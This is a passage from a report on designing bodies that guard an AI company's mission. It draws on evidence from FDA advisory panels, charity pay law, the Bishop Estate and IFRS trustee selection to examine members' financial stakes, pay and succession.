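A study of votes can't show whether a member knew that a launch was dangerous and voted for it anyway, or sincerely came to believe that it was safe. Experiments suggest that people form such sincere beliefs easily, and these are harder to guard against than knowingly bad votes.

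*Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) describes experiments in which pairs of participants read the same file from a lawsuit, where an injured motorcyclist wanted $100,000 from a driver. One participant played the motorcyclist and the other the driver, and they bargained over a settlement for real money. Before bargaining, each privately predicted what a judge would award and could earn a bonus for accuracy. Those playing the motorcyclist predicted about $14,500 more on average than those playing the driver, although they would have earned more by being objective.

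When participants learned their roles before reading the file, 28% of pairs failed to settle, compared with 6% when they learned their roles afterwards. People who know which side they are on seem to read the evidence differently from the start. Warning participants about the bias did not help, but asking them to list the weaknesses in their own case did.

A guardian with shares in the AI company could go wrong in the same way. She opens the report on the hospital tests hoping that the problem is small, and she finds the reassuring passages more convincing. She can do this and still pass every test of good faith. Selling her shares just before the vote would not help much, because by then she has formed her view of the evidence.

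If a stake biases a member without her knowledge, disclosing it may not let her colleagues correct for the bias, because disclosure may also increase it. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) tested this with jars of coins. Some participants estimated the value of a jar that they saw only briefly from a distance, and they earned more for accurate estimates. Others examined the jar closely and advised them. The advisers suggested about $16 on average when they earned more for accurate estimates, about $20 when they earned more for high estimates and this was not disclosed, and about $24 when it was disclosed to the estimators.

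Estimators who knew of the conflict discounted the advice, but not enough to offset the extra exaggeration. They earned less with disclosure than without it, while their advisers earned more. Advisers may exaggerate more after disclosure because they expect listeners to discount the advice, or because they feel that listeners who have been warned can look after themselves.

Unlike strangers in a laboratory, board members know each other and meet repeatedly. A member who exaggerates may lose her colleagues' trust, although those who are her friends may feel it rude to discount her advice. The FDA's experience gives some reason to doubt that disclosure is enough on its own. In 2002 the agency asked for fuller disclosure at meetings on particular products, and members soon gave nearly all the required details, but Lurie and colleagues found that rates of conflict and recusal hardly changed.

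### From drug panels to a standing board

The FDA studies mostly cover small stakes. At the time of the 2006 study, the agency automatically excluded anyone whose investments in an affected company exceeded $100,000 or 15% of their net worth. In Ackerley and colleagues' data, 83% of consulting ties were worth $10,000 or less, and only two investments were above $100,000. No study of these panels could have measured the effect of $10 million in shares. Such a holding would probably have at least as much effect as a $5,000 fee, but we can't assume that bias grows in proportion to the money.

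A guardian's stake also differs from that of many of the drug experts, who had ties to several competing companies. A guardian who owns shares in the company she guards resembles the members in Pham-Kanter's study who had ties only to the sponsor, and they were the ones who showed a bias.

A small bias matters more on a small board, especially if most members share it. If five guardians vote on a launch and each has a 50% chance of voting yes, the launch has a 50% chance of approval. If one of them has a stake that raises her chance of voting yes to 60%, the chance of approval rises to about 54%. If all five have such a stake, it rises to 68%. The FDA's panels nearly always included many members without financial ties, and the agency made the final decision itself, whereas a mission-guarding body may have no one above it to correct a mistake.

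Bias is harder to detect on a standing board than on a drug panel for two reasons. The drug panels voted in public on a question that someone else had written, but a board can avoid a vote by keeping the delay off its agenda. Drug experts also meet for only a day or two, while guardians work with the same executives for years, so the FDA data can't show whether long service makes a member more loyal to the company or more sceptical of it.

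### The case for giving members a stake

All this supports barring members from holding a financial stake, but a stake might also make them work harder. A guardian who owns no shares and earns a fixed fee might receive 300 pages of a model's test results the night before a meeting. Reading them would take all evening, and challenging the chief executive would make the next year unpleasant. If she skims the report and votes with management, she loses nothing, and if criminals later use the model against hospitals, she can say that she relied on the experts. A colleague with $1 million in shares has a strong reason to read the report, since a scandal could wipe out much of her savings.

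The argument that members work harder if they hold shares is a serious one, because a body without conflicts of interest is useless if its members don't do the work. A designer could strengthen the case for shares by requiring members to hold them until ten years after they leave. A quick profit from a product launch would then be worth little to members if the launch led to a disaster later.

Such a stake still makes its owner care only about losses that fall on the company. Suppose delaying the model is certain to cost the company $200 million. Launching it now carries a 5% risk of an attack that would cost the company $1 billion in lawsuits and lost sales, and would cost hospitals and patients another $10 billion.

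- Expected cost of launching to the company: 5% × $1 billion = $50 million
- Expected cost of launching to everyone: 5% × $11 billion = $550 million

A diligent shareholder reads all 300 pages, works out that launching saves the company $150 million on average, and votes to launch. Having to hold her shares for ten years would not change her vote. If an attack would cost the company itself $6 billion, its expected loss would be $300 million, and she would vote to delay. Her stake therefore makes her a good guardian when the company would bear enough of the harm itself, but the body exists mainly for cases where it would not.

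Research on ordinary companies gives some support to the claim that a financial stake makes members work harder. Bhagat and Bolton (2008), in *Corporate Governance and Firm Performance*, found that US companies whose directors owned more stock had better operating results and were more likely to replace their managers after poor results. Morck, Shleifer and Vishny (1988), in *Management Ownership and Market Valuation*, compared market value with the cost of replacing assets at 371 large US companies. The ratio of value to replacement cost rose as the board's combined holding went from nothing to 5% of the shares, fell between 5% and 25%, and rose again more slowly above 25%. One reading is that a moderate stake makes directors work harder, while a larger one also lets them protect their own positions.

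These patterns don't establish that the shares caused the results. A director with 10,000 shares at $50 owns $500,000 of stock, and if the price doubles, she owns $1 million. A study that measures holdings in dollars would find that directors of successful companies have larger stakes, even if the stakes had no effect. Directors may also buy more shares when they know the company is doing well, and companies that are easier to run well may attract directors who want to invest.

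Researchers can partly address this problem by following the same companies over time. Himmelberg, Hubbard and Palia (1999) did this for shares held by managers and directors in *Understanding the Determinants of Managerial Ownership*. After accounting for lasting differences between companies, they could not conclude that changes in ownership affected performance. Giving shares to randomly chosen directors would be a better test, but companies have little reason to do it.

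Even a perfect experiment of this kind would answer only part of the question, because the studies measure profit or market value. A board that delays a profitable model for the sake of the mission would look like a poor performer by those measures. Evidence on companies owned by foundations is more directly relevant.

### The people who know most

Barring members from holding financial stakes also shrinks the pool of candidates. An earlier report by GAO, the US Congress's audit agency, found broad agreement among FDA staff and former committee members that the experts the FDA wanted were the ones companies wanted for their research. AI developers likewise want to hire the people best able to tell whether a model is dangerous.

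In 2007 Congress limited the number of waivers the FDA could grant to members with conflicts, a limit it removed in 2012. According to Cooper and Golec, the law effectively excluded conflicted members, the average expertise of the panels fell sharply, and votes for approval increased. If less expert members are easier to persuade, a rule meant to prevent bias towards companies could help them instead. But votes for approval may have increased partly for other reasons, such as a better set of drugs.

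Other evidence suggests that excluding people with financial conflicts is often manageable. Of the 16 committees in the study by Lurie and colleagues, 7 had conflict rates of 20% or less. The earlier GAO report found that the FDA relied heavily on word of mouth to find members and might have had less trouble if it had searched more widely. GAO's *FDA Advisory Committees* (2026) counted 496 invitations to 17 meetings of the committees that review opioids, with 15 recusals and only one waiver. These figures probably understate the difficulty, since people with obvious conflicts may never get onto the list. The difficulty also varies by field. The cancer drug committee needed 24 waivers over roughly the same period.

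A waiver lets an expert with a conflict of interest take part when her knowledge is worth the risk. The waiver for the opioid committees went to a member with between $25,000 and $50,000 of stock in two competing firms, less than 5% of her investments outside property. FDA officials decide on waivers for the panels, but the members of a self-perpetuating body might have to grant them to one another. The reasons for waivers can also easily become obscure. In 2019 the FDA withdrew its guidance on how it judges financial conflicts, and GAO found in March 2026 that the agency had still not published a replacement.

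A board could also hear the expert without giving her a vote. The FDA invites guest speakers on these terms, and they don't need a formal waiver. Of the 22 who spoke at the opioid meetings, 15 made a statement about their financial interests. This arrangement gives the board the expert's knowledge and keeps her out of the vote, but like the adviser with the coin jar, she may give worse advice after disclosing her interest. The board could reduce that risk by hearing two experts with opposite interests, or by asking an expert without financial ties to check the data behind the advice.

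A cooling-off period makes a candidate wait between leaving the company and joining the body. After two years without pay or shares, a former engineer no longer gains from a launch and still understands roughly how the models work. After ten years she is safely independent, but much of her knowledge is out of date. Waiting does not change the attitude that Lurie and colleagues suspected was behind some of the votes, and she may still have close friends at the company.

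### Pressures that remain without a stake

Friendship has measurable effects on ordinary boards. In *It Pays to Have Friends*, Hwang and Kim (2009) studied the 100 largest US companies and looked for social ties between directors and chief executives, such as a shared university, military service or home region. By the usual tests, 87% of the boards were independent, but only 62% were when social ties were also counted. Chief executives whose boards passed both tests earned less, and their jobs depended more on the company's performance. A guardian who owns no shares may still be reluctant to delay an old friend's product.

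Ideology can push a member in either direction. The National Academies' *Ensuring Committee Integrity* treats "intellectual bias", in which a member's convictions distort her judgment, separately from financial conflicts. An earlier draft of Cooper and Golec's work, *Conflicts of Interest on Expert Committees*, found that expertise and links to advocacy groups predicted members' votes better than financial ties did. On an AI company's board, one member may believe that each month of delay causes deaths by postponing cures, and another that no powerful model should ever go on sale. Neither would profit from the vote, but either might ignore the hospital test results. Excluding people with strong views would not help much, since a person who doesn't care about the mission is unlikely to defend it.

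Advocacy groups may also take money from the companies concerned. In *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives*, Kanter and Mankowitz (2026) argue that the FDA has paid less attention to these ties than to those of its scientists.

Members may also weigh their reputation and career prospects, which are harder to measure than a financial stake and don't appear on disclosure forms. A guardian in her thirties may want to work elsewhere in the AI industry one day, even if she has promised never to join this company. If she blocks a launch over a problem that turns out to be trivial, other employers may remember her as difficult. A famous professor near retirement has less to fear from employers but may care what newspapers and colleagues think. She could vote for a delay because people would blame her for a disaster but hardly notice the benefits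 of a launch.

Perhaps the greatest remaining pressure comes from management's control of information. The FDA's panels at least have the agency's own scientists to examine a company's claims, but companies still influence what members hear. In an analysis of 1,481 public testimonies reported by PharmaVoice, 43% came from speakers who disclosed a conflict, often because someone had paid for their travel or lodging. Gentilini and colleagues found that the odds of favourable testimony were three to six times as high for speakers with financial conflicts. A company can therefore try to influence a panel without paying its members.

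A strict board may learn less than a friendly one. *A Theory of Friendly Boards* (Adams and Ferreira, 2007) presents a mathematical model of a chief executive who decides how much to tell directors. If he shares more, their advice improves, but they also learn enough to overrule him. He therefore has less reason to be open with directors who are likely to interfere. Guardians who hold no shares in the company and whose job is to stop some launches are such directors. They need a right to see the raw test results and money to hire their own testers, because an executive who expects them to say no has good reason to send them only a short summary.

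## Limits on members' pay

A guardian who owns no shares in the AI company can still lose money by voting to delay a launch if the seat pays well. Suppose guardians earn $150,000 a year for a five-year term, and the people who decide on reappointment oppose the delay. If voting for it lowers a guardian's chance of a second term from 90% to 50%, her expected loss is $300,000 (40% of $750,000). A guardian with $1.5 million in shares would lose the same amount if the delay cut the company's value by 20%. If the seat paid $15,000 a year, the expected loss for the guardian without shares would be only $30,000.

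A member's other income also affects how much she relies on the fee. A retired executive with $10 million in savings can easily give up $150,000 a year, but for an academic who earns $90,000 elsewhere, the fee is more than 60% of her income. A member has a reason not to annoy anyone who controls her fee, including the chief executive if he sets the guardians' budget and her colleagues if the body renews its own members. In a body that renews its own members, a high fee can therefore discourage dissent even when nobody outside applies any pressure.

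Abolishing pay creates other problems. Reading a model's test results properly takes days, and the people who can do that without pay are mostly wealthy, retired or on somebody else's payroll. An investment firm might keep paying a partner's salary while she sits on the body, so she would receive nothing from the company but still have an employer with an interest in her vote. Others might accept an unpaid seat for its prestige and then be too busy to do the reading.

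### What US law treats as too much

US charities may pay their board members, but section 4958 of the Internal Revenue Code taxes excessive payments. Congress enacted it in 1996, after the head of the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) testified that the agency needed a penalty short of revoking a charity's tax exemption. Revocation mostly hurts the people the charity serves. Under section 4958, the overpaid insider instead owes a tax on the excess benefit, which is the part of the payment that exceeds the value of what the charity received.

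IRS examiners follow the steps in the agency's manual, *7.27.30 Taxes on Excess Benefit Transactions*. They first check whether the recipient is an insider, meaning someone who could exercise substantial influence over the charity at any time in the previous five years. Voting board members, chief executives and finance chiefs always count. So do their spouses, siblings, ancestors and descendants down to great-grandchildren, most of those relatives' spouses, and companies in which insiders hold more than 35% of the votes. The list of relatives does not include unmarried partners. A founder or large donor may count, depending on the facts.

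The examiners then ask what similar organisations would ordinarily pay for similar services in similar circumstances. They count nearly everything the member receives, including bonuses, severance, deferred pay and cheap loans. The comparison may include for-profit companies, and this can justify much higher pay than comparing only with other charities. Pay that a court has approved may still be unreasonable.

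A charity can put the burden of proof on the IRS by taking three steps:

1. People without a conflict of interest approve the pay in advance. The member concerned may answer their questions but must leave before they debate and vote.
2. Before deciding, they obtain and rely on suitable data about comparable pay. For a charity with annual receipts below $1 million, figures from three similar organisations are enough.
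3. They record the terms, the data, who was present and who voted, by their next meeting or within 60 days, whichever is later.

The IRS must then presume the pay is reasonable unless it finds enough evidence to undermine the comparison. A charity that skips these steps loses this protection, but its pay may still be reasonable.

A body whose members all draw fees will struggle with the first step. Under the manual's conflict test, a member may not approve a colleague's pay if that colleague has approved or will approve hers. Five guardians who vote on one another's fees therefore cannot secure the presumption themselves. They can authorise outsiders to decide, if state law permits, but those outsiders must not depend on the guardians for pay.

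Suppose a charity pays a board member $400,000 for a year's service worth $150,000:

- Excess benefit: $400,000 − $150,000 = $250,000
- First tax: 25% × $250,000 = $62,500
- Second tax, if she does not repay in time: 200% × $250,000 = $500,000

She owes both taxes herself. To avoid the second, she must repay the $250,000 in cash with interest before the IRS assesses the first tax or sends her a formal notice that she owes it. Even after that, the IRS may cancel the second tax if she repays within a further 90-day period, according to its *Intermediate sanctions*. If she repays only part, the 200% tax applies to the rest. These rates are current as of March, when the Congressional Research Service (2026) listed them in *The Prohibitions on Private Inurement & Benefit by Tax-Exempt Organizations*.

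A member who repays as soon as the IRS catches her avoids the second tax and loses only $62,500 and some interest. If the IRS never catches her, she keeps $250,000. Someone who cared only about money would come out ahead on average unless the chance of being caught exceeded 80%, and understaffed regulators are unlikely to catch that many. She probably values her reputation and her seat more than the tax.

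Her colleagues risk even less. Those who knowingly and wilfully approved the payment, without reasonable cause, owe 10% of the excess. That would be $25,000 here, but the law caps it at $20,000 for all of them together, or $4,000 each if five share it. Staying silent can count as taking part. Members are protected if they opposed the payment, and usually also if they relied on a lawyer's reasoned written opinion, even if the lawyer turns out to be wrong.

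The tax also has an exception for fixed payments under a binding written contract with someone who was not an insider just before signing it. A board could promise a new member $400,000 a year before she joins, and as long as she does the work, the IRS could not tax the excess, though it could still challenge the charity's exemption. The exception ends when the board renews or extends the contract, or once it could cancel the contract without penalty. When a body picks its own members, their first-term pay is therefore largely outside the rule.

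Many mission-guarding bodies fall outside section 4958. According to the eCFR, the official online edition of US federal regulations, the section applies only to charities and social welfare organisations, and excludes private foundations and government bodies. Private foundations instead face the self-dealing taxes in section 4941, which also cover excessive pay. Neither section covers non-charitable purpose trusts or the boards of ordinary companies or PBCs. If such a trust paid a trustee $400,000 for work worth $150,000, someone with the right to sue would have to object.

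The examiners also count benefits from companies a charity controls, so a director paid by both the charity and its commercial subsidiary must justify the total.

### Unpaid trustees in England and Wales

Charity trustees in England and Wales generally serve without pay. This is because, unless authorised, they must not put themselves in a position where their own interests conflict with their duty to the charity, according to an older version of *Trustee expenses and payments*, guidance from their regulator, the Charity Commission. US law allows trustees to be paid despite this conflict, but tries to limit the amount.

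The Charity Commission's *Paying a trustee for carrying out trustee duties* (2025) advises charities to consider paying someone for acting as a trustee only in exceptional circumstances and for a limited time. One example is a chair who oversees a year-long restructuring after an outside review has found serious problems. The trustees need a clear power in the charity's governing document or the Commission's permission. They must also consider alternatives, such as recruiting more trustees, and keep the amount reasonable. If they break the rules, the paid trustee or all the trustees may have to repay the money. This risk gives the unpaid trustees a much stronger reason to object than a share of $20,000 does.

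Money can reach a trustee in other ways. A charity can reimburse her expenses, which do not count as pay. It can buy goods or services from her under a statutory power, though BHP (2025), an accountancy firm, notes that trustees who benefit must be in the minority. With legal authority, it can also employ her or compensate her for lost earnings. Such compensation might suit a guardian with a demanding job, since it lets her serve without making the seat more lucrative than her own work.

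The Commission also warns that a paid trustee may become too influential, especially if she is the founder, the chair or a long-serving member. This is nearly the opposite of the risk that a member will be too timid because she fears losing her fee. When only one trustee is paid, she probably spends more time on the charity than the others and knows more about it, so they may defer to her. Paying every member the same would reduce this problem, but it would also give all of them a fee they could fear losing.

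The people who fill unpaid seats on charity boards tend to be older and better off. The Charity Commission's *Trusteeship* (2025) analysed a survey of 2,194 trustees, and Civil Society's *Lack of diversity and legal expertise on charity boards, regulator's research finds* reported that their median age was between 65 and 69, that 54% were retired and that 8% were under 45. In an earlier survey, covered in UK Fundraising's *Charity Commission report on trustees urges greater diversity* (2017), 75% of trustees had household incomes above the national median. These results would fit with unpaid seats going to people who can afford to take them. But retired people also have more time and experience, and might fill most of the seats even if charities paid.

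Unpaid service can still bring rewards. In the 2025 survey, 57% of trustees aged 30 or under said the role helped their careers. This is harmless for most charities, but career hopes could sway a young guardian of an AI company.

Some charities might want to pay trustees in order to attract people who could not otherwise serve. The law firm Mills & Reeve noticed that the Commission's new guidance had dropped a section on offering benefits to make boards more diverse.

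There is little evidence on whether pay makes boards work harder. In Ostrower's survey of US nonprofits, boards that looked for members willing to give their time were more active in almost every area, and boards that had trouble recruiting were less active. Pay might help a board that struggles to find members, but it might also attract people who mainly want the money. The survey cannot separate those effects. The Bishop Estate in Hawaii has tried both very high and moderate pay.

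### The Bishop Estate

Princess Bernice Pauahi Bishop died in 1884 and left most of her estate in trust to found the Kamehameha Schools, which educate Native Hawaiians. Her will directed the justices of Hawaii's Supreme Court to choose new trustees, and required the trustees to report to the chief justice every year. On paper this looks like a strong safeguard, because the trustees could not choose their own successors and the justices had no share in the trust's income.

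State law limited the fees of the Bishop Estate's trustees to about 2% of the trust's annual revenues, but the estate was so rich that this still allowed very large fees. According to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *For Trustees Who Run Hawaii's Bishop Estate, the Rewards Are Influence*, each of the five trustees took more than $1.5 million over two years and waived another $1 million. The paper's sources said that trustees of foundations with fees tied to investment earnings generally received less than $100,000 a year.

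The formula also gave the trustees something close to a financial stake in the trust's revenue, although they owned no shares. The limit on their fees rose by about $200,000 if the trust earned an extra $10 million, but did not rise if they spent an extra $10 million on teaching children.

Such high pay also meant that the justices could give a politician or a fellow judge a position worth more than $750,000 a year. The trustees of the time included a former chief justice of the same court. Outside appointment prevented the trustees from choosing their own friends, but it allowed the justices to appoint friends of theirs. Anyone who sued the trustees might also end up appealing to the judges who had appointed them.

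The arrangement collapsed in 1999. In a letter of 19 April, four justices confirmed that they would no longer appoint trustees, a decision they had first announced in December 1997. The IRS was threatening to revoke the trust's tax exemption unless the trustees left. In May a probate judge removed four of them, at first temporarily, and accepted the fifth's resignation. The threat had worked, although revoking the exemption would have taken money from the schools, not the trustees. In August the trust and the IRS signed a closing agreement, which settles a tax dispute permanently. A later editorial in The Honolulu Advertiser called the trustees greedy and said they had schemed to profit even more from their positions.

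In January 2000 the probate court took over the power to appoint trustees and set up a new selection procedure. Matsubara, Sonnenberg and Gusman Wong (2024) reviewed the procedure for the court in *Special Masters' Report on the Trustees' Petition for Review of Trustee Selection* and concluded that it was "not broken". They recommended that the court publish the résumés of the people who screen candidates, and that the trustees tell the screeners which skills the board needs. But they advised against letting a sitting trustee or the chief executive join the screening committee. The court revised the procedure in February 2025.

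Hawai'i Free Press' *Search is on for a new KSBE Trustee* (2025) describes the current system. The court appoints seven volunteers, who name three finalists for public comment. A judge then chooses one of them for a five-year term, which can be extended by five years. A trustee can earn at most $186,928 a year, made up of $146,928 plus $2,500 for each of up to 16 meetings.

The court also controls the trustees' pay, and it has offered them more than they would accept. In 2004 the trustees waived extra pay that the court had found they deserved. In 2008 a court-appointed committee proposed $75,000 a year plus $1,500 a meeting for up to 75 meetings, according to Kamehameha Schools' *CEO team message trustee compensation report filed*. That would have allowed up to $187,500 a year. In February 2009 a judge approved less than that, raising the maximum from $97,500 to $165,000, as the Honolulu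 Star-Bulletin's *Kamehameha trustees take pay cut* (2009) reported. Within hours the trustees refused the increase and cut their own pay by 10%. The trust's assets had fallen by more than $1.7 billion, Daysog noted in the Advertiser.

The committee had a reasonable case for paying more. The Honolulu Advertiser reported that the committee's consultant, Mercer, found the trustees worked two and a half to three days a week, more than twice as much as comparable boards. That is 125 to 150 days over 50 weeks, so the old maximum of $97,500 came to $650 to $780 a day. The trustees evidently kept doing the work for much less than their predecessors had received.

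The pay, the appointers, the length of terms and public attention all changed at about the same time, so it is hard to say which change made the difference. Trustees who took office after a scandal about greed also had an unusually strong reason to refuse a raise. Still, the old system is good evidence that outside appointment does not protect a body whose members are paid very large sums.

### Ways to set the fee

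An AI company's founders could combine several limits on what its guardians earn.

| Design | What it helps to prevent | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed fee | A bonus for approving a launch | Fear of losing the seat |
| Cap | Fees that members cannot afford to lose | Pressure to raise the cap |
| Pay set by outsiders | Members voting themselves a raise | Outsiders who are generous or depend on management |
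| Cash only | Gains from a higher share price | Dependence on a large cash fee |
| Ban on later employment | Votes cast in the hope of a job | Fewer candidates and informal favours |

A fixed fee works best if nobody can change it during a member's term. The company could put five years of fees into a separate account when a member joins, so that an angry chief executive could not withhold them. This does not remove her wish for a second term, but a longer, non-renewable term would. Paying by the meeting encourages attendance but also unnecessary meetings. Under the 2008 proposal for the Kamehameha Schools, meeting fees could have made up 60% of a trustee's maximum pay, compared with 21% under the current terms.

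The cap should reflect what members would otherwise earn in the time the job takes. If the job takes 30 days a year and a suitable expert earns $1,500 a day, a fee of $45,000 would replace her lost income. She could then resign on principle without losing money overall, since she could go back to her other work. A fee of $400,000 for the same 30 days would be very hard to give up.

Outsiders who set pay usually compare it with what similar boards receive, as section 4958 encourages. This can push fees up, because if every board pays slightly more than the typical board in its comparison, the typical fee rises and boards can use it to justify another increase the next year. The founders could avoid this by linking the fee to inflation and requiring the outsiders to publicly explain any larger rise. They also need to decide who chooses the outsiders, because a consultant who wants more business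 from the company may be reluctant to disappoint its management.

Paying members in cash keeps them from acquiring the financial stake they are barred from holding, but only if the amount is fixed. A cash bonus tied to revenue would give a member much the same incentive as shares, as the Bishop Estate's pay formula did for its trustees. The founders should therefore ban any pay that varies with revenue, profit or the share price.

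Without a ban on later employment, the other limits may achieve little. A guardian on $45,000 a year who hopes for a $700,000 job at the company has far more to gain from pleasing its executives than from keeping her seat. The ban also needs to cover consulting work and jobs at the company's main investors, because the company could use either to reward her.

Such a ban costs candidates money, and it costs the most for those with the most useful skills. Suppose an engineer thinks that, without the ban, there is a 20% chance she would take a job at the company paying $300,000 a year more than her alternatives. A two-year ban then costs her $120,000 on average, or $24,000 for each year of a five-year term, so the founders might have to raise her annual fee from $45,000 to $69,000 to recruit her. The higher fee gives her slightly more reason to hold on to her seat, but the ban removes a much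 larger reason to please the company.

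## How members choose their successors

In a self-perpetuating body, the sitting members choose who joins them. Rules about shares, pay and later jobs limit what a member can gain from her seat, but they do not determine who gets it. Choosing a new member may affect the company for longer than any single vote on a launch, because she will help to choose later members.

### Dartmouth College and the right to fill vacancies

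The best-known defence of this arrangement in American law grew out of a quarrel over a college president, recounted in *What Was the Dartmouth College Case Really About?* (O'Kelley, 2021). In 1769 King George III granted a charter that made twelve people the trustees of Dartmouth College in New Hampshire, with the right to choose their own successors. One of them, the founder Eleazar Wheelock, became president and could name the next president in his will. He named his son John, who dominated the college until he fell out with the trustees, who removed him in 1815.

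John Wheelock tried to regain his office, and the state legislature took his side. *Trustees of Dartmouth College v Woodward* describes a law of June 1816 that let the governor and his council add nine people to the twelve trustees. The nine newcomers would need only two of the old trustees to form a majority and control the college. The new board gave Wheelock his job back. The old trustees refused to recognise it, and for a while there were two rival Dartmouths, each with its own students and teachers.

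The old trustees sued, and in 1819 they won. The U.S. Supreme Court held that Dartmouth was a private corporation, even though it existed for education generally. Its charter was a contract, and because the U.S. Constitution forbids states to impair contracts, the state could not change the charter in any important way without the college's consent. The ruling stopped a government that disliked the trustees' decisions from adding members to change the outcome of a vote, but it did not protect the college from the trustees themselves.

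The ruling also left states a way to change charters. Cotter notes in *Trustees of Dartmouth College v. Woodward (1819)* that Justice Joseph Story, who agreed with the result, wrote that a legislature could reserve the power to amend a charter when granting it. How far founders can rely on the case today therefore depends partly on whether their state has reserved that power.

Self-selection has since become an ordinary option. Brakman Reiser (2003), in *Dismembering Civil Society*, counted 37 states, plus the District of Columbia, whose laws explicitly let a nonprofit choose between a board elected by voting members and one that picks its own successors. Nine more jurisdictions allowed the same choice in different wording. Many older statutes were written on the assumption that members would elect the board, much as shareholders do. That assumption weakened after 1964, when the American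 Bar Association published a model law under which a nonprofit "may have no members".

### One seat from first appointment to removal

The IFRS Foundation oversees two boards that write accounting and sustainability reporting standards for companies in much of the world. Companies may prefer lenient standards, but the foundation's trustees formally commit to the public interest. Deloitte's *IFRS Foundation Trustees* calls the 22 trustees a self-perpetuating board, but every appointment also needs the approval of a Monitoring Board of public authorities that regulate capital markets.

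Someone else has to pick the first members of any self-selecting body. According to the IFRS Foundation's constitution (2021), the foundation's predecessor set up a nominating committee in December 1999 to find the first trustees, who took office in May 2000. Founders have the most power at this step. Philanthropy Roundtable's *Governance*, a guide for donors, calls the first board the most important choice for a donor who wants later trustees to respect her intentions.

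Facebook, now Meta, gradually gave up the power to choose the members of its Oversight Board. The board makes binding decisions about content on the company's platforms but does not control the company, so it is only a partial example of a mission-guarding body. According to Facebook's *Welcoming the Oversight Board* (2020), the company picked four co-chairs, who then worked with it to choose 16 more members. Under the board's charter (Oversight Board, 2023), a committee of the board chooses later members. Meta and the public may suggest candidates, and the trustees of a separate trust formally appoint the members.

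Meta announced its withdrawal from the selection process only after its first choices were established on the Oversight Board. When the Board announced that it would soon be solely responsible for choosing members, it reported that 17 of those appointed in 2020 began second terms in April 2023. Meta had chosen, or helped to choose, all 17. A founder's influence can therefore last well beyond its formal role, although this does not mean that the members favour Meta.

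The rules should limit how long a seat may stay empty after a member leaves. Without a deadline, three guardians on a board of five who agree with one another can leave the other two seats unfilled to avoid an argument. The IFRS constitution fixes the number of trustees at 22, but a fixed number helps only if somebody can act when there are too few members. The founders of an AI company could let a court fill any seat that has been vacant for six months.

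According to the IFRS Foundation, the trustees then advertise each vacancy on its website and in The Economist, and take nominations for at least four weeks. A Nominating Committee reviews the names and draws up a shortlist, which the full group of trustees then approves. The committee's chair and at least two other members meet the candidates. Advertising opens the search to people the trustees don't know, but the committee gains the most power at this stage because it decides which names the other trustees discuss.

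Before the final decision, an outside firm investigates the preferred candidates. Some of the foundation's executives review the findings before most of the trustees see them. This gives the executives an early look at people who may supervise them, and perhaps a chance to raise doubts about a demanding candidate. The guardians of an AI company would do better to keep such findings from its executives.

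The trustees must also consult accountants, investors, regulators, academics and others. These outsiders can point out a problem that the committee has missed, but they have no vote. They would have somewhat more influence if the trustees had to publish serious objections, with a reply, before appointing anyone.

The voting rules make appointment fairly easy. At least 60% of the trustees (14 of 22) must attend, and a simple majority of those voting decides. If exactly 14 attend and all vote, eight can approve a candidate. Under the IFRS Foundation Monitoring Board's *Memorandum of Understanding to Strengthen the Institutional Framework* (2023), the trustees then put forward one candidate for each seat and explain their choice. The Monitoring Board can suggest names beforehand, but once the trustees have put forward a candidate, it can only accept that person or make the trustees start again.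 Rejecting a respectable person is awkward, so the trustees have most of the power. By contrast, the judge at the Kamehameha Schools has a real choice because he receives three finalists.

A trustee normally serves three years and can serve a second term. Short terms give power to whoever decides on renewal, which in a self-selecting body means the trustee's colleagues. This is a particular concern where terms last only one year, as they do for Anthropic's trustees. Staggering the terms slows both a takeover and the repair of a bad board. If one of five seats comes up each year, replacing a majority takes three years, whereas a single meeting could do it if all five come up together.

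When an IFRS trustee wants a second term, the Nominating Committee's chair interviews her and collects comments from the chairs of the committees she serves on. The Nominating Committee also compares her with outside candidates, which makes renewal less automatic. But a trustee who has quarrelled with a committee chair needs favourable comments from that chair.

Steven Maijoor, for example, became a trustee in January 2023, and Forvis Mazars' *Appointment and reappointment of Trustees at the IFRS Foundation* (2026) lists his renewal for three more years. In August the IFRS Foundation (2026) announced that he would chair the trustees from January 2027, after a search that the Nominating Committee led with help from recruitment firms. A chair chosen from among the trustees can serve at most nine consecutive years across both roles, so he must leave by the end of 2031.

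The trustees set that nine-year limit themselves, and in 2018 they amended their constitution to let chairs and vice-chairs serve longer. They may have had good reasons, since an experienced chair is hard to replace. Still, a limit constrains members less if they can extend their own terms without anyone else's permission.

Removing a trustee is much harder than appointing one. It requires the votes of 75% of all the trustees, or 17 votes, on grounds of poor performance, misbehaviour or incapacity. The trustee under threat and five allies can therefore block it. The high threshold protects lazy members as much as honest dissenters.

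Under the Oversight Board's charter, the trustees may remove a member for breaking the code of conduct, but not for her decisions about content. An AI company could similarly allow a guardian to be removed for hiding shares or missing half the meetings, but never for voting to delay a launch.

### Which qualification criteria bind the members

Bill Daniels, an American donor, left his foundation a list of friends to call when it needed new directors. Its president told the Philanthropy Roundtable that a list of qualities to look for would have been more helpful. Members who never met the founder can still apply written criteria after his friends have died. But some criteria limit members' choices much more than others.

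The criteria differ in whether they rest on facts an outsider can check or on judgement, and in whether they apply to each candidate or to the body as a whole. The entries below about regions and professional backgrounds come from the IFRS constitution, and the rest would suit an AI company.

| | Facts that an outsider can check | Matters of judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Each member | Owns no shares; has not worked for the company in the past two years | Understands AI; has good character; is committed to the mission |
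| The whole body | Six trustees from Europe, six from the Americas, six from Asia-Oceania and one from Africa | A balance of professional backgrounds |

Members can interpret "commitment to the mission" much more freely than a ban on owning shares, because a candidate either owns shares or does not. Three of five guardians might believe that it is safest to launch models quickly and learn from the mistakes. They could then sincerely conclude that a candidate who favours delay does not understand safety, and reject her for lacking commitment. Donn Weinberg, quoted by the Philanthropy Roundtable, warns that trustees with their own ideologies will "start to change the meaning of words".

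The IFRS Foundation's rules include a loose criterion. Besides the 19 regional seats, three seats are open to people from anywhere. The trustees look for people who have global experience, come from emerging economies or do not fit easily into one region. But they may also choose someone from a region that already has its own seats if they think the person has exceptional skills. This criterion is loose because a trustee who wants a particular candidate can usually find something exceptional about them.

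Strict tests are therefore better at excluding people than at determining who is chosen from the rest. If bans on owning shares and on recent employment cut a list of 60 candidates to 25, a majority that wants an ally can still look for one among the 25.

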